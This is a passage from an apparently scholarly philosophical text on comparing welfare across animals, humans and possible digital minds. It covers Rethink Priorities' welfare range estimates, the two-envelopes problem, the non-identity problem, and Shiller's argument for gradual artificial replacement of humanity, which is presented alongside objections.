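Rethink Priorities has made the most detailed attempt to collect such evidence. In a project that began in 2021, the philosopher Bob Fischer led a team that estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed animals, from pigs to silkworms, as fractions of the human range. The results appeared in Fischer (2023), *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*.

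Rethink Priorities wanted to help charities compare work for animals with work for people. Many charities measure the good they do in disability-adjusted life years averted, each worth a year of human life in full health. Rethink Priorities shows how to convert a hen's welfare into this unit. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. If a hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5 and a cage-free system would raise her to −1.25, she gains 1.25. A year of full human health is worth 50, so each year the change does as much good for one hen as 0.025 years of healthy human life, and as much for forty hens as one full year.

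This example assumes that a hen can suffer as much as she can enjoy. If her range instead ran from −9 to 1, it would be just as wide, but the same reform would raise her from −4.5 to −2.25. That gain is worth 0.045 of a healthy year, nearly twice as much as in the first case. We therefore need to know where the neutral point falls as well as how wide the range is.

How much an animal is worth compared with a person depends on its lifespan as well as its welfare range. If an animal has half the human range and lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80, its capacity for welfare over a lifetime is a sixteenth of the human's. Rethink Priorities sets the top of the human range at the average welfare of a person in full health, which is presumably well below the greatest pleasure a person can feel.

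### From traits to a number

The team assumed that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these assumptions, they only had to estimate how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can be. Nobody can measure that directly, so they looked for observable traits that might vary with it.

The team began with theories about what feelings are for. Feelings may help an animal judge how good or bad something is, compare unlike options, or learn. On any of these theories, how intensely an animal can feel may be connected with how complex its thinking and decisions are and how varied its emotions are. The team chose more than 90 traits that might indicate how species differ in these ways, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to earn a reward. Reviewers then searched the scientific literature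 and judged whether each species was likely to have each trait.

Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these judgments into numbers. "Likely yes" means a probability between 0.75 and 1, and "lean no" means one between 0.25 and 0.5. For each trait, a computer program picks a probability from the interval and assigns the trait to the animal with that probability. It then adds up the results, counting a trait five times as much if the team was confident that it mattered, and divides the animal's total by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. The program repeats this process 10,000 times.

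Suppose there were only four traits, and one counted five times as much as each of the others. A human, with all four, would score 8. If a pig had the important trait and one other in a particular run, it would score 6, and its range would be 6/8, or 0.75 of a human's. The team used eight models that included different traits or treated the totals differently. A model that cubed both totals would give the same pig 216/512, or about 0.42.

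Two adjustments follow. The first is for the speed of experience, which may be related to how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to the animal. The team thought there was a 70 per cent chance that species differ meaningfully in this speed, and a 40 per cent chance that flicker rates roughly track it, so they gave flicker rates a 28 per cent chance of mattering. The second adjustment multiplies the range by the probability that the animal feels anything. The program then combines the eight models, giving each an equal chance of being right.

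The table gives the results for six of the animals. The middle columns show the median range, with a human's set at 1, and the span from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The last column gives the median probability that the animal is sentient.

| Animal | Median range | 5th to 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.97 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.90 |
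| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.33 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.31 |

These figures are from January 2023. Fischer later edited a book about the project, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), which revised them. Its estimates for shrimp and black soldier flies are higher, so the low figures for small animals need particular caution.

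The intervals are very wide. The top of the pig's interval is about 200 times the bottom, and the shrimp's runs from zero to more than the human value. Duffy adds that the intervals reflect uncertainty about the traits and about which model is right, but not about the whole approach. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, though it thinks they are the best available.

### Which assumptions matter most

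For fish and invertebrates, much depends on the probability of sentience. The chicken's median range is nearly four times the carp's, but dividing each median by the animal's probability of sentience gives about 0.37 for the chicken and 0.27 for the carp. This method is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gap is mainly due to the team being much surer that chickens are sentient. The team had no earlier estimate of the probability that carp are sentient, so it started from the one for crabs.

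Rethink Priorities' estimates give bees a wider welfare range than salmon, which the team finds implausible. The same rough division gives about 0.17 for both, so the bees' higher figure also seems to come from the estimates of sentience. The team kept the result because it could find no principled way to change it and worried about its own bias towards animals with backbones.

Missing research also lowers the scores. When reviewers found no evidence about a trait, the program treated the animal as lacking it, so a carp got no credit for traits that nobody had looked for in carp. However, scientists rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which could make the estimates too high. Rethink Priorities agrees that this is a good objection but doesn't know how large a correction to make.

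According to Rethink Priorities, giving up hedonism might lower the animals' figures by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too. A two-thirds cut would give the pig about 0.17 of the human range. A person who also gives pigs a lower moral status would reduce the pig's weight further. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of the 2024 volume, that differences in capacity amount to moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions.

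When Duffy added a ninth model that used only an animal's number of neurons relative to a human's, the pig's median fell only from 0.515 to 0.512. The change was small because the new model got only a ninth of the weight. Someone convinced that neurons are what matter would give it all the weight, and no result of the simulation could show that they were wrong.

### Two otters and a plate of crayfish

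Better data about traits might narrow the intervals, but we would still have to decide what we can infer from them about feelings. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she used to work with. If we gave each otter some crayfish and combined its calls and changes in heart rate into a score, Paddy might score 200 and Sneezy 100.

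Paddy may be enjoying her crayfish twice as much as Sneezy, or Sneezy may be enjoying his at least as much and showing it less. Both explanations fit the scores. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the data don't determine which explanation is right. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, since a reserved otter would presumably be just as reserved the next time.

To compare the otters, we have to assume that they are alike in some way. We could assume that they have the same capacity for welfare. Suppose Paddy's scores range from 15 on her worst days to 350 on her best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. The crayfish brought each of them to nearly 60 per cent of their highest score, so they enjoyed the meal about equally. This is the zero-one rule applied to feelings. Alternatively, we could assume that a given score indicates the same strength of feeling in both otters. Then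 Paddy did enjoy the meal twice as much, and can probably feel greater pleasure than Sneezy can.

Browning thinks we have good grounds for the first assumption when two animals have similar brain structures and their ancestors faced similar pressures. The structures that produce feelings seem to have a common origin in all mammals, for example. For the second assumption, we need evidence that the same mechanism connects feelings to the response we measure. A shared mechanism is more likely for heart rate than for behaviour, which can mean different things even in closely related species. Rats urinate in a new place because they are frightened, whereas mice do it to mark their territory. Hormones can mislead us too, since tethering lowers the levels of certain stress hormones in bulls but raises them in pigs.

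Sometimes we can test which assumption fits better. If Paddy reacts more strongly than Sneezy on many different measures, she probably feels more strongly. If she leads on some and he leads on others, they more likely just express themselves differently. But this test works only if the measures are independent, because ten measures driven by the same brain signal provide no more evidence than one.

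When the animals respond in much the same way across many conditions, we can make both assumptions. It would be a strange coincidence if one otter felt less than the other but exaggerated by exactly the right amount to hide it. Browning expects such closely matching responses to be rare, and she thinks we will often lack good grounds for either assumption when we compare different species.

Browning's example is a zoo manager who can afford either a heated rock for a lion or some new logs for ten lungfish. Lions and lungfish may differ greatly in how intensely they feel, and they probably share few measurable signs of feeling. She suggests that the manager could decide by a different principle, such as treating each animal's best possible life as equally important. Another is to choose only changes that leave no animal worse off, but both the rock and the logs pass that test. She adds that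 we need only as much confidence as the decision requires, and the manager will do some good either way.

Browning's analysis also applies to Rethink Priorities' method. She thinks that using traits such as neural complexity to estimate capacity is a version of the second assumption, because it assumes that a trait is related to intensity of feeling in the same way in every species. Reversal learning, for example, might be associated with stronger feelings in mammals but not in bees. The team included many traits partly because it had no independent way to check which ones indicate intensity.

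### Dividing one score by another

Both Browning and Rethink Priorities assume that the feelings of different animals lie on one scale of intensity. A number such as 0.332 is meaningful only if a chicken and a human are comparable, so it can't be used to show that they are. The program would produce a number for any two things that somebody had scored. We could score *War and Peace* and a pair of bell-bottoms on ten signs of quality and divide the trousers' total by the novel's, but a result of 0.4 wouldn't identify any respect in which the trousers are 40 per cent as good as the novel.

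Wide intervals don't avoid this problem, because they represent doubt about where a chicken belongs on the scale while assuming that there is a scale. Korsgaard could accept everything in the table of traits and still reject the ratio. If you think there is a 30 per cent chance that chickens and humans can't be compared in welfare, you can't enter this into the program as a 30 per cent chance that the chicken's range is zero, because a range of zero would mean that the chicken feels nothing.

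The estimates are most useful to someone who already believes in a common scale, perhaps for the reasons hedonists give. Such a person might have assumed that a chicken's feelings are a thousand times weaker than ours. Rethink Priorities examines what evidence there is for so large a gap, and says it doesn't posit differences it can't support. It gives about a 65 per cent chance that the welfare ranges of humans, pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are all within a factor of ten of each other, assuming that hedonism is true and these animals can feel.

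### The two-envelopes problem

Even if there is a common scale, averaging over our uncertainty can give contradictory answers. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 times a human's. The average is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, so a chicken seems to count for about half as much as a human.

If we instead use the chicken's range as the unit, the human's range is equally likely to be 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. A chicken then counts for 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a human. The two possibilities and their probabilities are the same as before, but this answer is about a twenty-fifth of the first.

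The name comes from an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain double or half your amount. That averages 25 per cent more than you have, so you seem to have a reason to keep swapping. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a version in which you can help either two elephants or one human. You think it equally likely that an elephant counts for as much as a human or for a quarter as much. If you measure in humans, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 1/2, an average of 1.25, so you should help them. If you measure in pairs of elephants, helping the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so you should help the human.

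The contradiction disappears once we say which range we know, because the two results start from different information. Suppose we know that the human range is 100 units, and the chicken's is equally likely to be 1 or 100. The chicken's range then averages 50.5 units, and the ratio of chicken to human is 0.505. If we know instead that the chicken's range is 1 unit, and the human's is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the human's range averages 50.5 units and the ratio is about 0.02.

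*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that we should use human units, because we know our own feelings directly and are uncertain how other animals' feelings compare with them. On this view the answer is 0.505. Rethink Priorities uses human units too, and also reports medians, which don't cause the problem. If the median chicken range is 0.332 of a human's, the median human range is about 3 times a chicken's, whichever species we use as the unit. But a charity that wants to do the most good on average needs the average, not the median.

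The solution works less well when another species makes the comparison too. Suppose aliens know their own feelings but are unsure about ours, and both sides think an alien's stubbed toe is equally likely to hurt ten times as much as a human's or a tenth as much. In human units the alien's toe averages (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, so we should look after the alien's toe first. But the aliens make the same calculation in their own units and conclude that our toes matter about five times as much as theirs. We could avoid this disagreement by fixing an exchange rate between the two units in advance, for example by counting a human's experience of a stubbed toe the same as an alien's. Both sides would then get the same answer, but it would depend on the rate we had chosen, and choosing equality resembles the zero-one rule.

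There may also be nothing to hold fixed if we are uncertain about ethics as well as about animals. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes a case in which there is a 50 per cent chance that hedonism is true, and if it is, an animal charity does 500 times as much good as a health charity. The health charity can still do more good on average if enough is at stake for people when hedonism is false. To work out the average, we have to compare amounts of good under hedonism with amounts under a rival theory. According to the essay, this alone doesn't defeat the case for helping animals.

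*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) discusses whether the two envelopes problem affects Rethink Priorities' estimates. A comment on the essay suggests that an AI deciding between humans and chickens might not need a common unit. The AI could instead use a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes in proportion to how likely it is to be true. It could use this method to decide what to do, but not to work out how a chicken's welfare range compares with a human's.

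### When there is no common ancestor

Apart from the aliens, the examples so far compare related animals. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) ask how to compare the welfare of a being whose brain is made of cells with that of one that runs on silicon. They imagine Jeff, a human with a papercut, and Fob, a virtual human with a severed virtual artery. If Fob can suffer, a doctor who could treat only one of them would need to know which has more at stake.

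Researchers who compare an elephant with an ant can point to some shared ancestry and to nervous systems with roughly similar functions. Fischer and Sebo think these similarities are what justify using observable traits as signs of intensity, if anything does. The feelings of an artificial mind might have a different origin, structure and function. Even if humans and artificial minds both have a state that makes them avoid things, we may have no way to work out how much human pain, if any, corresponds to a given amount of that state in the machine. In Browning's terms, we would have lost the usual grounds for both assumptions.

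Fischer and Sebo are still cautiously optimistic. They point out that some experts once thought we couldn't compare even two humans, and others thought we couldn't compare two species, but researchers then developed methods that are good enough for some purposes. They think the same may happen again. But the earlier methods worked by finding broader similarities, such as those among all mammals or all animals with nerves. Brains and computers may have general similarities of structure or function, but it isn't clear that these would be enough.

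Their next reason is that a rough comparison is often enough. If a house is on fire and you can save only the elephant or the ant, you don't need to know exactly how much more the elephant would suffer. Sometimes we only need to know whether an experience is good or bad. If a policy makes every human and every artificial mind better off, we can approve of it without comparing their gains.

Unlike ants, artificial minds might also be able to tell us how they feel. Fischer and Sebo think it reasonable to distrust such reports at present, but hope that research on AI safety will make some of them more trustworthy. Even an honest report might not be enough to compare a successor's pain with ours. If a successor rates its pain 9 out of 10, we learn where the pain falls within its own range, but not how wide that range is. If it says that its pain is worse than any human's, it needs some way to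 know what human pain is like.

Finally, they note that the comparison may be easier if welfare consists of satisfied desires or achievements rather than experiences, because we might be able to observe some of these directly. But the earlier difficulties of measuring desires and weighing goods would remain.

Fischer and Sebo acknowledge that feelings in silicon might be a different type of state from feelings in brains, which would make them incomparable even in principle. They also take seriously Korsgaard's view that each form of life has its own standard. They argue that we should still try to make these comparisons, even if we will probably fail, because so many lives could depend on the result. This is a good reason to do the research, but, as they say, it doesn't make success more likely. They also recommend developing ways to make decisions without such comparisons.

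More recently, researchers have mostly studied whether AI systems feel anything, a question that comes before how much they feel. Rethink Priorities has built a Digital Consciousness Model that combines several theories of consciousness, and published a detailed account of it in January 2026. The probability of sentience was only the last number in the calculation for a pig or a carp, so researchers with a similar probability for an AI system would still need to estimate its welfare range.

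### A thousand times the human capacity

Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A digital mind might have much more intense feelings than any animal. It might run on faster chips and so have many more experiences in an hour. It could also add hardware to support more of the mental processes that matter for welfare, which a human brain can't do. Designers might leave out the tendency to get used to good things, so its pleasures wouldn't fade.

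Suppose the electricity and food that give Maria 10 units of welfare a year could give such a mind 10,000. If we want as much welfare as possible, the mind has a much stronger claim to them than she does.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts how likely digital minds are, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 50 per cent chance that one will exist by 2050 and a 65 per cent chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

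For some questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. Some thought it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Respondents were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the average was 23.1 per cent and the most common was zero. Some respondents thought ten years was too short, or that companies would have little reason to build such minds. Others doubted that a thousand times the computing power would bring a thousand times the welfare.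 But one respondent noted that even a few super-beneficiaries could have most of the welfare. If so, 7.5 per cent may be a compromise between two very different futures, one in which super-beneficiaries have little or no welfare and one in which they have most of it.

Some respondents questioned whether 1,000 times a human's capacity means anything. They suspected that comparing welfare across different types of mind might be incoherent, or that scaling up experience in this way relied on dubious assumptions about intensity. Respondents raised similar doubts about the earlier question on total capacity, which rested on the assumption that human and digital welfare are at least roughly comparable. The survey can't settle this, because its answers are meaningful only if the comparison is. An answer of zero might have come from someone who thought the question meaningless, or from someone who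 understood it and thought super-beneficiaries very unlikely.

The doubt is stronger for some super-beneficiaries than for others. Suppose a computer runs an exact copy of Maria's brain 1,000 times as fast as the original. If the copy has feelings like hers, it lives through 1,000 years of them every calendar year. We can explain the figure by counting years if the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts for the one who has it. One respondent raised the possibility that calendar time matters instead, in which case the extra speed would add nothing.

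The figure is harder to interpret for a successor whose pleasures are 1,000 times as intense as Maria's. Maria might be able to say that finishing a proof gives her about twice as much pleasure as a good lunch, but she has never had a pleasure 1,000 times as intense as another considerable one. If the successor's feelings are also of a different type from hers, we would need to know what makes the figure 1,000 and not 500, which no survey or simulation has established.

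## If one kind replaces another, who is better off?

Suppose that humans and successors share a scale of welfare, on which 0 marks a life whose good and bad parts exactly balance. Humanity must choose between two futures. In the first, ten billion more humans live, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. In the second, ten billion successors live instead, each with a lifetime welfare of 80. Each person alive today fares equally well in both.

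Each of the ten billion beings in the second future has 30 more than each human in the first, but nobody goes from 50 to 80. The humans exist only in the first future and the successors only in the second, so we can't find anyone whose life goes better in one future than in the other.

### The non-identity problem

Something similar happens when humans follow humans. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, asks how many of us could truly claim that we would exist even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Large changes in how people live affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, everyone alive may exist only because of such a change.

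Parfit imagines a community that can conserve or deplete its resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. To match our case, suppose that depletion leads to ten billion later humans with a welfare of 50, and that conservation would have led to ten billion different humans with a welfare of 80. The first group's lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Depletion is therefore not worse for them, or for anyone else who ever lives. Most people still think it is the worse choice, and the *non-identity problem* is to explain why.

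Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle explains why depleting resources is wrong. If it covers successors too, it also favours replacing humans with an equal number of successors who would have better lives. Anyone who objects that replacement would benefit nobody therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't excuse depletion.

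The principle can be uncomfortable for those who exist. In another of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. If we think she should have waited, we have to say it would have been better if that other child had existed instead of him. Parfit says he could accept this even if he were the child. Accepting it wouldn't mean that his existence was bad, or that his mother was irrational not to regret having him. A human living in the first future could likewise agree that the successors' future would have been better, and still be glad to be alive.

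### Can existing be better than never existing?

John Broome argues that the successors can't be better off than if they had never existed. If it were better for Maria to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case there would have been no Maria for it to be worse for.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that Broome's second step doesn't follow from his first. "Better for" relates three things: two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so we can compare the one in which Maria lives with the one in which she never does, whichever of them is actual. But Maria has to exist for either to be better for her. Since she does exist, living can be better for her than never existing, and never existing can be worse. If she had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse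 for her, because the relation would have lacked its person. They suggest that we expect the comparison to hold either way because we are used to comparing outcomes that both contain the person.

It is less clear what it means for existing to be better or worse for Maria than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare at all, not even zero. They propose imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Maria. The angel would prefer her to exist if her life was going to be worth living, and not to exist if it was going to be torment. Using this test requires understanding what it is to prefer something for Maria's sake, and they admit that this may be hard to explain without already assuming that we know what is better for her.

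Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, denies that anyone is better off for having been created, since nothing has value for you if you don't exist, not even neutral value. He still thinks that when we create people, we can create things that are good for them. Parfit (2017) takes a similar view in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He says a good life is good in itself for the person who has it, as friendship is, and doesn't have to be better than some alternative. He calls this an *existential benefit*.

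Some philosophers accept that creating someone can harm them but deny that it can benefit them. Parfit thinks this combination can't be right. Suppose we cause Sam to exist and to suffer for fifty years. If this is bad for Sam, even though never existing wouldn't have been better for him, then it should also be possible for a happy life to be good for someone who would otherwise never have existed.

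None of this is enough to rank our two futures, because the successors could say that their lives are good for them, and the ten billion humans in the other future could say the same. Parfit therefore adds the Wide Principle, according to which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the people are different. He applies it to Clare, who can either conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. If she doesn't wait, she benefits her child, but much less than she could have benefited the other one. By the same reasoning, the human future is in one way worse, because it gives each person a benefit of 50 when the other future would have given each successor 80.

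### Totals, averages and the people affected

The successors' future is better whether we judge by total welfare (800 billion against 500 billion) or average welfare (80 against 50). The two measures agree only because both futures contain the same number of beings. If the same resources could support twenty billion successors at 30, their future would be better than the humans' on total welfare (600 billion against 500 billion) but worse on average welfare. With only five billion successors at 80, it would be worse on total welfare but better on average welfare.

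The total view easily solves the non-identity problem, because on this view it doesn't matter who has the welfare. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that the view leads to what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A trillion successors with a welfare of 1 each would have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, so on the total view their future would be better than either of our two futures.

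The average view avoids this result but leads to another strange one. Suppose ten billion successors at 30 could live alongside the ten billion humans at 50 without making the humans any worse off. The average would fall from 50 to 40, so on this view the successors' existence would make the world worse, even though their lives would be well worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz count this against the view.

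On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing can't be better than never existing, then neither of our futures is better than the other. Korsgaard reaches the same conclusion, because she thinks that whatever is good must be good for some particular creature. But suppose that today's humans would be slightly less happy if successors took over. Then the human future is better for them, while the successors' future is better for nobody. A person-affecting view can therefore count against replacement without ranking humans above successors.

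But this version of the view has a serious problem. If we had to choose between ten billion successors who will live in bliss and ten billion different successors who will live in agony, with no effect on anyone else, the view implies that the first future isn't better than the second, because no one exists in both. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a similar example and find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept the result.

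They recommend keeping the person-affecting idea but accepting that existing can be better than never existing. The blissful future is then better for the successors who live in it. But in the choice between humans and successors, each future is better for ten billion beings, so the person-affecting idea is compatible with either ranking.

Their answer also makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose ten billion humans each have a welfare of 50, and a change would raise them to 51 and add a trillion successors at 1. If existing is better for the successors than never existing, this change is better for everyone. A second change would then give every human and successor a welfare of 2, which makes welfare equal and raises the total from 1,510 billion to 2,020 billion. If both changes are improvements, then about a trillion beings at 2 are better than ten billion humans at 50. Arrhenius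 and Rabinowicz say that we can either accept this or become more cautious about assuming that an outcome is better whenever it is better for everyone.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that, given certain assumptions, we should choose the successors. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including being conscious, falling in love and writing novels. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel. Artificial creatures could instead be wise, caring, emotionally stable and healthy forever.

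Shiller then defends the *Future Beneficence Principle*, according to which we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so at relatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if our choice changes who will exist. He thinks most people already accept a similar principle about harm. For example, it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own economic gain, even if the people who suffer for it would not have existed had we chosen otherwise.

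A critic might accept the principle about harm but reject the one about benefits, because we usually have a stronger duty not to hurt people than to help them. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to apply when our choice determines who will exist. Polluters may not make any particular future person worse off. We can then say only that they chose a future with less well-being over one with more. We would do the same if we chose humans at 50 over successors at 80.

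His second argument is that most important policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, we would have to reject nearly all of these policies. The good effects can outweigh the bad only if we give some weight to improving future lives.

Someone could still say that we have a duty not to make the future worse than it was going to be, but no duty to make it better. Shiller replies that there may be no fact about how the future was going to be, because that depends on what we choose. This reply is less convincing if one option is for people to go on having children as they always have.

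Shiller concludes that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. He compares it to Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter morally that an artificial child would be made of silicon. He adds that the case for replacing all animal life on Earth is about as plausible, since this would also end the suffering of wild animals.

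Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He doesn't claim that people have a duty to give up having children, since they may have a right to decide this for themselves. Nor does his thesis permit anyone to kill humans or force the change on them. Each generation could have fewer children than the last until no humans were left, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

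Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfections make human life deeper, because achievements mean little if we can't fail. He agrees that good lives need obstacles, but thinks it very unlikely that ours contain exactly the right ones. Nobody teaches their children to handle money badly so that they will appreciate financial security later. If some obstacles improve a life, designers could include only those.

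The second objection is that we could use medicine and genetics to improve humans instead. Shiller expects building new minds to be easier than repairing human ones, because our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would also need food and a great deal of land. Artificial creatures might not, so the same resources could support many more of them.

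The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, who all have much the same bodies and minds. Humans have also destroyed a lot of natural diversity, and it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If the species has value in itself, a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve it.

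Shiller says that we can also read the argument as a *reductio*, in which an unacceptable conclusion counts against the assumptions that led to it. He suggests three points on which sceptics might disagree. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because better science might prove them wrong and leave them with no moral objection. They could say that humans have a kind of value that successors can't replace, though he doesn't see what it would be. Or they could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view.

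### The premise he doesn't defend

Sceptics can also dispute a fourth point, Shiller's assumption that we can rank the lives of different kinds of being and that the successors' lives would be better. He never says what standard of welfare he is using or why it applies to both kinds. The 50 and the 80 in our example rest on the same assumption.

Shiller says that human lives fall well short of optimal, while well-designed artificial lives could come much closer. If he means optimal for their own kind, he is using the own-kind standard, which doesn't by itself show that one kind's lives contain more welfare than another's. To support his conclusion, he needs a single standard for both kinds, such as pleasure or a list of goods.

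His premise is most plausible for successors who are very similar to us. An artificial copy of Maria with healthy kidneys, for example, could enjoy the same friendships and mathematics without the daily pain. We can say that the copy's life goes better, for the same reason we can say Maria's own life would go better if a doctor cured her. If we had ten billion successors like this, the ranking would be as secure as many that we make between humans.

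The claim that the successors would be better off than us becomes less secure the less they resemble us, because comparisons of welfare get vaguer as minds differ more. But Shiller's answer to the objection about diversity relies on successors that are much more varied than humans. He could avoid the vagueness by supposing that they all resemble healthy, good-natured humans, but then he would need another answer to the objection.

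### Are beings just containers for welfare?

Someone might accept the ranking and still object that the argument treats humans as containers for value. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer describes a view on which sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and "it does not matter if a receptacle gets broken" as long as we can pour its contents into another. On this view, replacing ten billion humans with ten billion successors would be like moving the contents to bigger containers.

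Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that utilitarians don't have to think of people this way. He considers a case in which someone is killed in the prime of life and replaced with a slightly happier person. Most of us think this would be a bad exchange. Utilitarians can agree, he says, because they can count it as a further harm when death cuts short a person's plans and projects. This gives them a reason not to kill Maria and replace her with a successor, but it isn't an objection to Shiller's proposal, in which everyone alive gets to finish their life.

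Chappell then separates two reasons why a utilitarian might relieve Bob's pain. The utilitarian might just want less pain in the world, in which case Bob is only the place where the pain is. Or she might want to relieve the pain because it is bad for Bob. Chappell agrees that the first attitude is perverse, but utilitarians are free to take the second.

The objection might still apply in another form. Suppose Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people, and both would benefit equally. If she only wants to maximize welfare, she will be as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks this indifference would be a moral mistake. But Connie could care about each person separately. She would then feel torn, because whichever person she saves, she loses someone who matters in their own right. She can still weigh one person's good against another's,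 as long as she sees that a gain for one doesn't cancel the other's loss.

This is a good reply when both people exist. In our two futures, neither the ten billion humans nor the ten billion successors exist yet, and Chappell concedes that such cases are harder. We can't want something for the sake of a particular person who may never exist. He suggests we could still want each possible life to happen "for the sake of the world", and regret the ones that don't. If this fails, he thinks merely possible people may be interchangeable, and every moral theory would have to accept that.

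If he is right, the container objection is strong against killing existing humans to make room for successors, but weak against gradual replacement, because humans who never exist can't be treated as disposable containers. Chappell leaves open whether we should favour people who already exist over new and happier ones.

### Would it be bad for humanity to end?

Many people will feel that something terrible happens in the second future even if nobody dies early. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. If humanity continues, others survive them, and he asks why that matters.

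James Lenman argued in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that human extinction may not matter in itself. Humanity will end eventually, whatever we do. If we view all of history from a detached standpoint, and don't think the total number of humans matters, it is hard to say why a later end would be better. Shiller relies on this argument and adds that extinction should be even easier to accept if something better replaces us.

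One could reply to Lenman that the number of people matters, because each happy life makes the world better. Human extinction would then be a huge loss. But the successors would have happy lives too, and by that measure their 800 billion units of welfare would more than make up for the humans' lost 500 billion. So from a detached standpoint, neither Lenman's view nor this reply gives us a reason to prefer humans.

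Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She adopts *contractualism*, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject, and argues that only the last two reasons count. On her view, a painless and voluntary replacement would be wrong only if it traumatised the people living through it. Shiller hopes it wouldn't, because the last humans would have company.

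Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, contrasts *equivalence views*, which hold that extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad, with *further-loss views*, which hold that something else is lost as well. On an equivalence view, extinction through a hostile AI would be terrible because of the deaths, but there may be nothing wrong with the gradual change Shiller describes. Someone who holds a further-loss view has to say what else would be lost and whether successors could replace it.

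Lenman thought we can give better reasons for wanting humanity to go on if we speak as members of particular generations rather than from a detached standpoint. Toby Handfield agrees that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species sooner, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

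### Keeping humanity without ranking it first

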